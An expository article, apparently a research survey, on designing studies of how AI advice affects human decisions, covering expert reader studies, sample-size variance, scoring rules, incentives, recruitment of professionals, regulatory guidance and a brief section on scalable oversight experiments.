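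The size of the benefit is much less likely to carry over from novices to experts, because people who start further behind the AI have more to gain. The prostate study showed that novices' rates of over-reliance are also a poor guide to experts' rates. If experts are more accurate than the AI, or have information about a case that it lacks, its effect on them may even be the opposite of its effect on novices.

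A researcher can check part of this by having a few experts judge the study's cases without advice and comparing their accuracy with the AI's. If the experts are much less accurate, novices may be adequate for testing whether a human reviewer improves on the AI. If the experts and the AI are about equally accurate, the results for the Stall Catchers volunteers most evenly matched with the AI suggest that the effect of advice will be hard to predict, and the researcher will need to test it on experts.

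As AI improves, experts who outperformed an older system may do worse than its successor, so older findings that experts with AI outperform either alone may no longer hold. Novice studies would then be a better guide to whether people with AI outperform AI alone, but they would still be a poor guide to how much experts gain or which mistakes they catch.

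## How to get a precise answer from few experts

A researcher who needs experts may find only five or ten. Radiology has a standard design for this situation, the multi-reader multi-case study. Several readers each judge the same set of past cases twice, once with the AI and once without. Researchers also use this design to compare two kinds of scan. Such studies usually have 4 to 10 radiologists, 25 to 100 patients with the disease and 25 to 100 without it, according to *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*.

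When every reader works both with and without the AI, differences in skill mostly cancel out. A radiologist who goes from 60% right to 65% with the AI and one who goes from 85% to 90% both gain five points. If the first worked only with the AI and the second only without it, the AI would appear to do harm. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, use data on scans for tears in the aorta to show how many fewer readers this design can require. Eight radiologists who read 134 cases with both imaging methods would be about as likely to reveal a given difference between the methods as 20 radiologists who read 135 cases with one method each.

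Makers of software that marks suspicious areas on scans have to show the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it improves readers' performance. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) allows both laboratory studies and trials in ordinary clinical work, but warns that a trial may need too many patients when the disease is rare. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* explains that the laboratory studies often add extra cases of disease and leave out the patient's history, because their purpose is to measure the AI's effect, not how well doctors perform at work. That reasoning holds only if the AI helps about as much in ordinary clinical work as it does in the laboratory, and early mammography software did not.

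### Order effects and the break between sessions

When readers see a case for the second time, they may remember it, have more practice or be more tired. Suppose the AI adds 4 points to accuracy and practice adds 2 points in the second session. Readers who start without the AI will seem to gain 6 points from it, and readers who start with it will seem to gain 2. If half the readers follow each order, the average gain is 4 points, which is correct. The errors do not cancel if the AI teaches readers something they still remember when they later work without it.

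*AI-Based Myocardial Segmentation and Attenuation Mapping Improved Detection of Myocardial Ischemia* describes a balanced crossover study with six readers and 119 heart scans. Each reader saw about half of the scans with the AI's colour maps and the rest without them, then saw each half under the other condition at least two weeks later.

In *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, Tomiyama, Yanagawa and colleagues (2026) used a fixed order instead. Six radiologists read 375 chest X-rays without AI and then again with one of two versions of the AI, and repeated the process a month later with the other version. One version was tuned to miss as few abnormalities as possible and the other to raise fewer false alarms. Since the unaided reading always came first, any improvement with the AI may come partly from seeing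 the X-rays a second time.

The study also shows how much repeated readings can vary. For lung opacities such as nodules, specificity was 57.3% with the version meant to reduce false alarms and 52.3% with the other, a difference Tomiyama and colleagues report as significant. But the unaided readings just before had already differed by almost as much (59.1% and 54.8%). Compared with those readings, the two versions lowered specificity by similar amounts, 1.8 and 2.5 points.

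The break between sessions, or washout period, is meant to let readers forget the cases. In *Radiologists' memory as a data protection risk*, by Fink, Römer and colleagues (2026), radiologists read ten chest X-rays and returned at least a day later, typically after about 35 hours, for a surprise memory test. They recognised 50% of the patients they had seen before, but also wrongly recognised 20% of those they had not. The repeated patients had new X-rays, so recognition might be higher for identical images, though it might be lower after a session with hundreds of cases. The study did not test whether recognising a patient changes the diagnosis, so its results support having a break but do not show how long it should be.

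The break between reading the same cases with and without AI varies widely across studies. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* describes a break of at least a month as common. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a review, found breaks from one week to six months. In four of the studies it covers, readers had no break and revised their first answers after seeing the AI's. That procedure is less realistic for a system that shows its answer from the start, and the FDA lists the timing of the advice among the factors that can affect performance.

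Another solution is never to show a reader the same case twice. In *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), 15 readers shared 45 cases. Each reader judged nine: three without AI, three with a general chatbot and three with a specialised AI agent. Three different readers judged each case, one under each condition. Memory of a case cannot affect this comparison, but differences between readers add more noise because nobody judges the same case under more than one condition.

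### Where the uncertainty comes from

Suppose that R readers each judge the same C cases with and without AI. The benefit is the share of right answers with the AI minus the share without it. The uncertainty of the estimated benefit has three parts:

variance = reader variance / R + case variance / C + residual variance / (R × C)

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, give an equivalent formula for psychology experiments. The values below are invented:

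- Reader variance is how much the benefit differs from reader to reader. A value of 0.0025 corresponds to a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.
- Case variance is how much the benefit differs from case to case, since an AI corrects people on some scans and misleads them on others. A value of 0.09 corresponds to a standard deviation of 30 points.
- Residual variance covers everything else, such as one reader's reaction to one particular scan, or plain inconsistency. A value of 0.2025 corresponds to a standard deviation of 45 points.

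The standard error is the square root of the total variance. The true benefit usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate.

| Study | Reader part | Case part | Residual part | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 experts, all judging the same 200 cases | 0.00025 | 0.00045 | 0.00010 | 0.028 |
| 300 crowdworkers, all judging the same 20 cases | 0.00001 | 0.00450 | 0.00003 | 0.067 |
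| 300 crowdworkers, judging 20 cases each, drawn evenly from 200 | 0.00001 | 0.00045 | 0.00003 | 0.022 |

The ten experts give a margin of error of about 6 points, and the 300 crowdworkers with 20 cases give about 13. The larger group makes three times as many judgments but gives a much less precise answer, because nearly all the uncertainty in its estimate comes from having so few cases. Recruiting 3,000 crowdworkers would still leave the standard error at 0.067. Judd and colleagues point out that many researchers expect enough participants to make up for a small set of cases. In one field they mention, the average experiment had 80 participants but only 12 people or items for them to judge.

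A common analysis hides this problem. If a researcher calculates each crowdworker's average gain and looks only at how those 300 averages vary, the standard error appears to be about 0.006. That figure is right for a conclusion about those 20 cases, but about ten times too small for a conclusion about cases in general. The analysis of the eight prostate radiologists had a similar flaw.

Giving the crowdworkers different cases solves the problem without taking more of their time. The last row of the table then has the smallest standard error of the three, but it shows how much the AI helps crowdworkers, not experts. If the AI adds 13 points to crowdworkers' accuracy and 3 points to experts', a larger crowdworker study will only give a more precise estimate of the 13-point gain.

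With these variances, the ten-expert study has a typical error of 2.8 points. The crowdworker study has a typical error of 2.2 points when estimating the result for crowdworkers, but when it is used to estimate the result for experts, its error also reflects the true difference between the two groups. If that difference exceeds about 1.8 points, the ten-expert study gives the better estimate.

### Spreading experts over more cases

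The same approach saves experts' time. Suppose each of the ten experts can judge only 40 cases with and without AI. If they all judge the same 40, the standard error is 0.055. If each judges a different 40, making 400 in total, it falls to 0.031. Judd and colleagues note that giving each participant different cases always increases a study's power, as long as each participant judges the same number of cases.

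Finding 400 cases with known answers is difficult and may require biopsies or years of follow-up. The experts also can no longer vote on the same case. A compromise is to divide both experts and cases into groups, with everyone in a group judging the same cases. *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction* (2026) describes a study with no shared cases. Its four readers had limited time, so each judged a different 160 of the 640 cases in each test.

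More cases cannot fully replace readers. Hillis and Schartz calculate how many cases a study of aortic scans would need for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in the AUC. Six readers would need 170 cases and five would need 213, but three would not reach that chance even with 2,000. In the invented example, three experts judging an unlimited number of cases would give a standard error of 0.029, slightly larger than with ten experts judging 200. The margin of error would be about 12 points, or more than four standard errors instead of two, because three people provide so little information about how much experts differ.

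Hillis and Schartz therefore recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for a conclusion about readers in general. If a study has fewer, they suggest limiting its conclusion to those readers. This removes the uncertainty about other readers, so a study with five readers would need 126 cases instead of 213. The narrower conclusion can be what an employer needs, as with the three fraud analysts.

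### What a few readers cannot show

A study that estimates the average benefit for experts well can still estimate the differences among them poorly. Suppose five of the ten experts are specialists and five are generalists. Even if every case affects both groups in the same way, the standard error of the difference between their benefits is 0.037. One group would have to gain over 8 points more than the other for the difference to be distinguishable from chance.

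Hillis and Schartz suggest that a researcher comparing trainees with qualified radiologists could limit the conclusion to the cases in the study, which makes a difference easier to detect. But each person belongs to only one group, so the comparison still depends on how many people are in each. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* reports a large study for this kind of research, with 17 readers and 500 cases, but only four of the readers were consultants.

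Variation among experts is also hard to estimate. Even if a researcher knew exactly how much each of ten experts gained, the true spread among all such experts could be from 0.7 to 1.8 times the spread in the sample. With three experts, it could be from about half to six times the spread in the sample. *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025), which had three readers, acknowledges that it can support only limited conclusions about how readers differ.

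A small sample may miss rare kinds of expert. If one radiologist in 50 accepts whatever the AI suggests, a sample of ten has about an 80% chance of including none who do. It may also miss rare specialties. If it includes only one specialist in childhood cancers and that person does badly with the AI, the reason may have nothing to do with the specialty.

### When an experiment can call a decision flawed

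A precise estimate may still not show that anyone decided badly. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, argue that an experiment must define four things before it can support such a claim:

- The states are the possible facts that the participant does not yet know, such as whether a flight will be late.
- The information is what the participant sees and how it relates to the states, such as how often flights with a given warning are late.
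- The actions are the options open to the participant, such as booking the flight or not.
- The scoring rule gives the value of each action in each state.

The researcher must tell participants enough to work out the best decision, which is the one with the highest expected score given the available information. Otherwise, participants have to guess what the researcher wants, and their answers may differ because their guesses do. The best decision can still turn out wrong. A person who takes an umbrella because of a reliable forecast has not made a mistake if it stays dry.

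Hullman and colleagues applied this standard to 46 of the studies in the 2021 survey by Lai and colleagues. The standard was relevant to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten of the 39 gave participants enough information in at least one version of the experiment, and seven did so in every version. Some researchers gave participants information that did not match the test. Most often, they reported the AI's accuracy on one set of cases and then tested participants on cases where its accuracy was different.

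### The best achievable score

Hullman and colleagues illustrate their argument with an AI that helps people decide whether to book flights. In one version, participants score 0.5 for booking a flight that is on time and −1 for booking one that is late. They score −0.5 for turning down a flight that is on time and 0.8 for turning down one that is late. If *p* is the chance of a delay, the expected scores are:

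booking = 0.5 × (1 − *p*) − 1 × *p* = 0.5 − 1.5*p*

not booking = −0.5 × (1 − *p*) + 0.8 × *p* = −0.5 + 1.3*p*

Booking is better when *p*, the chance of delay, is below about 36%. A participant should therefore turn down a flight with a 40% chance of delay, even though it will probably be on time.

Suppose the AI correctly gives 50 flights a 10% chance of delay and another 50 a 40% chance. On average, 25 of the 100 will be late.

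| Decisions | Accuracy | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Book every flight | 75% | 12.5 |
| Book only the flights with a 10% risk | 65% | 18.5 |
| Know in advance which flights will be late | 100% | 57.5 |

The best achievable score with the AI is 18.5. Someone without the AI who knew that a quarter of flights are late could score 12.5 by booking them all, so the AI's information is worth at most 6 points. A participant who scores 15.5 has gained half of that. The same score would look very poor next to the score that perfect knowledge would earn. Accuracy would be even more misleading, because the decisions that earn the best score are correct less often than booking every flight.

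With this benchmark, a researcher can ask why someone fell short. Hullman and colleagues distinguish four sources of loss. Participants may start with the wrong idea of how common delays are, misread the AI's estimate, combine it badly with what they already know, or judge the risk correctly but choose the wrong action. Someone who books the flights with a 40% risk could be making any of these errors. Asking participants to estimate the chance of delay as well as make a decision helps distinguish the errors. If they answer 40% and still book, their error is in the choice of action, provided they understood the scoring.

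### Professionals with wider goals

This standard is harder to apply to professionals because an experimenter's scoring rule may omit things that matter in professional work. A doctor may order another test because a patient is anxious, and a loan officer may want to keep a good customer. If the score counts only correct diagnoses or repaid loans, sensible decisions can look like errors.

Hullman and colleagues reply that leaving the goals vague does not reproduce the real ones in the laboratory, since participants no longer face the same consequences. They suggest that researchers could first study what people in a job value, then give those values to participants in a later experiment. The second fraud experiment did part of this by basing the costs of mistakes partly on the analysts' advice. This is harder in medicine or criminal justice, where professionals may disagree about how serious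 a mistake is or be unable to put a number on it.

Professionals also know things that the experimenter did not provide, so an experienced radiologist could beat a benchmark that accounts only for the AI's prediction. Hullman and colleagues propose collecting each person's own answer first and using the benchmark of Guo and colleagues, which is the best possible choice between that answer and the AI's. But a yes-or-no answer captures only part of what an expert knows. Two radiologists may both answer "no cancer", one because the scan looks clear and the other because she recognizes a suspicious shadow as an old scar. Only the second has a specific reason to reject the AI's warning about that shadow.

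Another objection, known as value collapse, is that a clear target can narrow people's behaviour in harmful ways. Professionals who know exactly how they will be scored may stop considering anything else. Hullman and colleagues accept that researchers may want to study the full range of people's values, but they regard that as descriptive research, in which researchers should not judge the decisions. When people's decisions vary because the instructions were unclear, that variation is not evidence that their values differ.

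A fully specified task can also stop resembling the real decision. Hullman and colleagues describe an imaginary voting experiment in which participants earn a bonus if their candidate wins, although their own votes do not affect the result. If voting has a small cost and participants understand the rules, none of them should vote. The task has a clear best answer but reveals little about real elections. Similarly, telling radiologists the exact base rate and how serious each error would be would make their decisions easier to judge but less like the ones they make at work.

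Researchers can avoid some of these problems by making a more limited claim. Hullman and colleagues agree that a randomised experiment can show that an AI changed people's accuracy even if the participants had no scoring rule, though such an experiment cannot show that people who worked without the AI decided badly. Researchers running a reader study could therefore report that radiologists with AI found three more cancers and raised ten more false alarms per 1,000 women, and leave each screening programme to decide whether that is an improvement.

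## How to bring professionals into studies

Researchers who need only ten experts still have to find them and give them tasks that resemble their usual work. Amarasinghe and colleagues set a strict standard that requires a real task, real data, real users and sound inference. They designed it for testing an AI's explanations, but it suits tests of an AI's advice equally well. Real data have gaps and oddities that tidy public datasets lack, and real users' unaided results provide a realistic baseline for the AI to improve on.

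Some studies recruit real users but lack the comparisons needed to support their conclusions. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise a 2018 study by Lundberg and colleagues, in which five anaesthetists used data from past operations to judge the risk of dangerously low oxygen. The anaesthetists did better with an AI's predictions and explanations than on their own. But none of them saw the predictions without the explanations, so the study could not show whether the explanations helped. The team could have added that condition without recruiting more doctors, though it would have taken more of the five doctors' time.

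A study can meet all four requirements without taking many working hours. In the 2022 fraud experiment, three analysts reviewed 3,500 orders in a total of about 45 hours, excluding the time the researchers assumed for escalated orders. Access was harder to get than the analysts' time, because the researchers needed the company's orders, fraud model and staff. They withheld the company's name so that they could publish detailed results.

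### Testing in stages

A team can save its experts for questions only they can answer. In *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) call for a stepwise path from accuracy tests to use in clinics. The table shows one way to divide that path into stages.

| Stage | What it can answer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | Do people understand the screen? Does a general effect exist at all? | Small payments and a few days |
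| Trainees | Are the real cases workable, and how long do they take? | Access to a course or a teaching hospital |
| Experts on past cases | How does the AI change skilled decisions? | Experts' time, and cases with known answers |
| Silent trial | Does the AI work on live data? | Connecting the software to live records |
| Randomised live use | Do decisions and outcomes improve? | Many cases, safeguards, and months or years |

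Crowdworkers are good at exposing faults in an experiment, such as an instruction that people misread. When one of the eight prostate radiologists used the drawing tool incorrectly, the researchers lost an eighth of their data on individual tumours. A pilot with crowdworkers might have revealed the problem for a few dollars.

Letting crowdworkers decide which designs go forward is riskier, because a design that fails with novices may still help experts. One such design, in which a second person settles disagreements with the AI, helped dermatologists.

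Unlike most crowdworkers, trainees can work on the real cases. A research team can run a pilot with medical students or junior analysts to check whether the cases are too easy and to estimate how much results vary, which it needs to know to calculate the sample size. But trainees' gains, like those of the rheumatology students, predict experts' gains poorly.

In a silent trial, the AI runs on live cases but the people making the decisions do not see its output. The trial puts no patient at risk and takes little of the experts' time, so it can run while they are still reading past cases and need not delay the programme. It can reveal that the AI's scores have shifted, as they did at the 12 British screening sites, or that the software responds too slowly, as it did in Nairobi. It cannot show how people will react to the advice.

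Live use can then begin with a few staff, and a randomised trial can follow if nothing goes wrong. A team that decides in advance which results would stop the programme is less likely to carry on out of habit.

### When novices are the right participants

If a tool is for the public, members of the public are the experts on how they will use it. The British chatbot trial would have been worse with doctors playing the patients, because doctors know which symptoms to mention. But people recruited through an online platform may be younger or more comfortable with computers than the tool's users, so a team still has to check who its participants are.

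Novices are also useful in research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways people can supervise an AI that knows more than they do. Researchers can imitate that situation by choosing participants who know less than today's AI. In a version called sandwiching, the AI knows more than the participants but less than a group of experts. The participants try to get correct answers from the AI, and the experts' knowledge is the standard for marking those answers. Using experts as participants would defeat the purpose, because they could answer from their own knowledge.

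Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people from Prolific questions that were hard without specialist knowledge. GPT-4 answered 75% of them correctly, and participants knew it was usually but not always right. Some participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before questioning it. This gave them no overall advantage, but it improved their accuracy on questions the model had got wrong. In a second experiment, participants checked the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

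Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment with more encouraging results and concluded that its participants had probably done well partly because they knew things the model did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. A study of oversight therefore has to measure what participants know beforehand, just as a reader study has to measure how well radiologists perform unaided.

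A crowdworker who knows no chemistry may be a poor stand-in for a chemist supervising an AI that is better at chemistry than the chemist is. Even a chemist who can't work out the full answer knows how to check a calculation and which claims to doubt. Researchers can now test this directly on some tasks where AI outperforms professionals, as o1-preview did on the written treatment decisions. Having professionals supervise the AI on those tasks would show whether people with relevant training make the same mistakes as novices.

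### Partnerships with employers

Professionals are hard to recruit one at a time. For *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, Yu, Talwalkar and their co-authors (2025) offered people a $100 gift card for a 45- to 60-minute interview about AI at work.

| Field | People contacted | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 24 | 6 |
| Public health and welfare | 13 | 4 |
| Law | 11 | 2 |
| Journalism | 10 | 4 |

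At the same rate, the roughly 50 hours of reading in the two prostate studies would cost $5,000 to $6,700, much more than a crowdworker experiment but modest for a research project. Finding enough professionals willing to do the reading is a bigger obstacle than the fee, and an employer can remove it.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, worked with Mars, a pet healthcare company that employs veterinary radiologists. They selected 24 radiologists, of whom 19 completed the experiment. Each looked at X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings, such as signs of disease in the chest, were present. Eleven saw the AI's answers with the X-rays. The other eight gave their own answers first, then saw the AI's and could revise their own.

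The radiologists who saw the AI's answers from the start agreed with it on 91% of findings, compared with 89% for those who answered first. The gap looks small because most findings were absent and easy to dismiss. When the AI reported a finding, the two groups agreed with it 71% and 65% of the time. Seeing the advice from the start improved accuracy when the AI was right and hurt it when the AI was wrong, so both groups had similar overall accuracy (91% and 90%).

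Those who answered first revised only 70 of 10,560 answers and kept about 95% of the answers that differed from the AI's. They found the AI useful for 17% of the X-rays, compared with 36% in the other group, though that difference could be due to chance.

These results matter for the many reliance experiments that ask for a first answer before showing the AI's advice. If answering first makes professionals stick to their own judgment, those experiments will overestimate how often people ignore a system that shows its advice at once. This may partly explain why the prostate radiologists seemed so reluctant to follow the AI in their first study. A team could avoid the problem by collecting first answers from one group and showing another group the advice immediately.

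The study still had limits despite the partnership. Fogliato and colleagues estimated beforehand that they had only about a 60% chance of detecting the effect they expected. Radiologists saw one image per dog and no medical history, although they would normally have more images and some background. If the two groups began with 12 people each, four dropped out of the group that answered first and only one dropped out of the other, which could have made the groups less comparable.

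The experiment still took little working time. The 19 radiologists spent about 60 hours on it in total, including a one-hour introduction and just over three minutes per X-ray. The researchers have published their software, so another team with access to specialists would not have to build its own.

Working with employers also lets researchers answer questions that no recruited sample can. Ogawa and colleagues point out that a workplace may require people to use an AI whether or not they trust it. A laboratory participant who dislikes a system can ignore it for an hour, but the advertising designers had to work with an AI's scores for years. Such partnerships make researchers somewhat dependent on the employer, which may have built the system or want to sell it. An agreement that lets the researchers publish whatever they find reduces this dependence.

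### Using work that experts do anyway

Some studies need no separate session, because researchers can hide test cases in routine work, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. The method suits any job in which cases arrive as files, such as reviewing orders or loan applications. It could also let researchers study bad advice under real conditions. Giving a doctor deliberately wrong advice about a real patient would be unethical, but a wrong recommendation about an invented patient harms nobody, provided the staff have agreed to take part and the test case is removed from the queue before anyone acts on it. The main drawbacks are the work of preparing convincing cases and the staff time they take up.

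Researchers can also share the expert decisions they have collected. Between 10 and 13 radiologists had already labelled each X-ray that Fogliato and colleagues used. With such a dataset, researchers can measure how much experts disagree, and a team without experts can check whether novices approach expert accuracy. Decisions made without AI are the most valuable because they do not depend on any particular system. They are more useful when the dataset includes confidence ratings and the time spent on each case. Privacy and commercial secrecy will prevent some datasets from being shared.

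Existing records sometimes contain an unplanned experiment. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect need an investigation. In August 2016 the county began giving them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the chance that a child would be removed from home or the family reported again. If the predicted risk of removal was high enough, the screen marked an investigation as mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without one.

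A software fault turned some of the score's inputs into zeros, so workers saw scores that were often slightly wrong and occasionally very wrong. The researchers recalculated the correct scores and compared them with what the workers did. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the score was introduced.

The workers paid at least some attention to the score. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it was introduced, but afterwards they chose more high-risk families. Among reports that should have carried the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

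They also did not follow the score blindly. They investigated 66% of all reports with the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that had it by mistake. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. The outcomes suggest that these were good choices, since among investigated families in that range, more than half of those whose displayed scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the rest.

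The workers may never have noticed the AI's errors, even though their decisions suggest that they did. They had heard the call and could look up the family's full history, including facts that the score had missed. A worker who relied on that information would investigate the riskier families more often, whatever score the screen showed. The workers had also learned the job before the score existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people trained with it would do as well.

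The fault was also not random, because zeros could only replace facts that a family had on record. Families whose scores were too low therefore differed from others with the same displayed score. A randomised trial would solve that problem, but it would be unethical to give call workers false scores about real children. A silent trial might have caught the fault if the county had compared the facts reaching the software with those in its records.

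### Pay and incentives

A professional who takes part in an experiment no longer has the usual reasons to decide well, so the researcher has to consider what will replace them. *Incentive-Tuning* reviewed 97 crowdworker studies and found little evidence that researchers had considered this. Fifty-two offered a bonus, usually for accuracy, but researchers rarely explained how they had chosen the amount. Only 12 discussed how pay might have affected their results, and eight did not mention pay at all.

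The review proposes that researchers decide what the payment should achieve, set a fair basic rate, design any bonus to encourage the behaviour they want, ask participants what they thought of it, and consider how it may have influenced the results. It recommends higher basic pay for tasks that need specialist skills, and a pilot to check that participants find the amount fair. It also offers a template for reporting these choices.

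The review covers only crowdworkers, but the advice matters at least as much for professionals, because a badly chosen bonus can work against their training. If a study paid radiologists the same amount for every correct answer, they would earn most by recalling only women who are more likely than not to have cancer, which would be disastrous in screening. If the scheme instead penalised a missed cancer ten times as heavily as a false alarm, they would earn most by recalling every woman whose chance of cancer is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. Researchers can ask the screening programme what the ratio should be.

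A bonus can also distort what an experiment measures. One of the review's examples is an experiment on whether people rely on AI appropriately. Paying extra for correct answers when the AI is wrong would encourage participants to look for its mistakes, so the experiment would no longer show how they behave without that incentive. The review suggests rewarding overall accuracy in this case. According to the review, penalties may raise the stakes but discourage people from taking part.

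Money cannot reproduce everything at stake in a job. For professionals, fair payment for their time and a scoring rule that matches their work probably matter more than a large bonus.

### Reporting rules and regulation

Journals and regulators can make it harder for researchers to overlook who took part in a study. A panel of 151 experts from 18 countries agreed on the contents of DECIDE-AI, the guideline by Vasey and colleagues for the first small studies of AI advice in live clinical use. According to *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, a review of how closely glaucoma studies follow the guideline, its checklist has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. Under the guideline, researchers should describe the intended users and how the system will fit into patients' care, and clinicians count as study participants along with patients.

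Other guidelines cover later stages. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, a 2026 review, says SPIRIT-AI applies to the plan for a trial and CONSORT-AI to the report of its results. Under CONSORT-AI, the report should state what skills users needed and what happened when the system made errors. These guidelines do not require researchers to recruit experts, but they let readers see at once when the participants were not the intended users.

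The US Food and Drug Administration's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) recommends a final test with representative users for devices whose misuse could cause serious harm. It suggests at least 15 participants from each distinct user group, and counts health professionals and the public as separate groups. Participants should receive the same training as real users, then take a break before the test, because people forget some of what they learn. They should not think aloud during the test, because people don't normally do that at work.

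The guidance also advises manufacturers not to use their own employees as test participants, except in rare cases where all the users are employees. The agency revised the guidance in August 2026, but its expectations for this kind of test did not fundamentally change, according to a summary by the consultancy Emergo by UL, *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026).

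Fifteen people are enough to find common problems but not rare ones. If one user in ten misreads a warning, a group of 15 has a 79% chance of including at least one who does. If one user in 20 misreads it, the chance is 54%. The test is meant to reveal dangerous mistakes in using a device, so passing it does not show that doctors diagnose more accurately with the AI's advice. A manufacturer that wants to claim that benefit still needs a reader study or a trial.

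### Volunteers, observation and changing AI

Professionals who agree to take part may differ from their colleagues. Yu, Talwalkar and their co-authors looked for candidates through collaborators and among people who had published about AI in their field. Half of their 16 interviewees used AI every day, and five were primarily researchers. That suited a study of people with experience of AI, but an experiment on a similar group could make a profession look more comfortable with AI than it is.

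Recruiting a whole team avoids volunteer bias. In the 2022 experiment, all the fraud analysts available for the work took part. Because there were so few of them, the researchers randomly assigned orders, rather than analysts, to conditions, which was enough to estimate the AI's effect on that team. Several employers could get a larger sample by running the same experiment on their own teams and combining the results. Where participation has to be voluntary, an employer can at least compare the volunteers' experience and past performance with everyone else's.

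People may also work differently when they know that researchers are watching. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest reminding participants to treat each case as they would on an ordinary day. Hidden test cases are a stronger remedy. The problem did not arise in the child-welfare records, because the workers made their decisions before anyone planned the study. In a randomised trial, extra care matters less if it affects both groups equally, but it can still hide a benefit, because people who double-check their work leave fewer mistakes for an AI to catch.

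The hardest objection to answer is that the AI may be out of date before the study ends. The experiments that Recchia and colleagues published in 2025 used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. A five-stage programme is more exposed to this problem than a single experiment.

When a new model appears, researchers can reuse saved expert decisions by running the model on the same cases and comparing its answers with the experts' unaided ones, which takes an afternoon. They can also calculate the best score anyone could reach by choosing correctly between the expert's answer and the model's on each case. Experts need to come back only if the new model's accuracy or the kind of mistake it makes differs enough from the previous model's to affect how they should use it.

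A live trial could test a policy of giving staff the latest approved version of a model instead of freezing one version for years. The result would then apply to what an employer would use, though an average across versions could hide a harmful update. Researchers would need to record which version produced each piece of advice and run each new version in the background before staff see its advice. If random assignment continues throughout the trial, they can compare the groups separately before and after each update.
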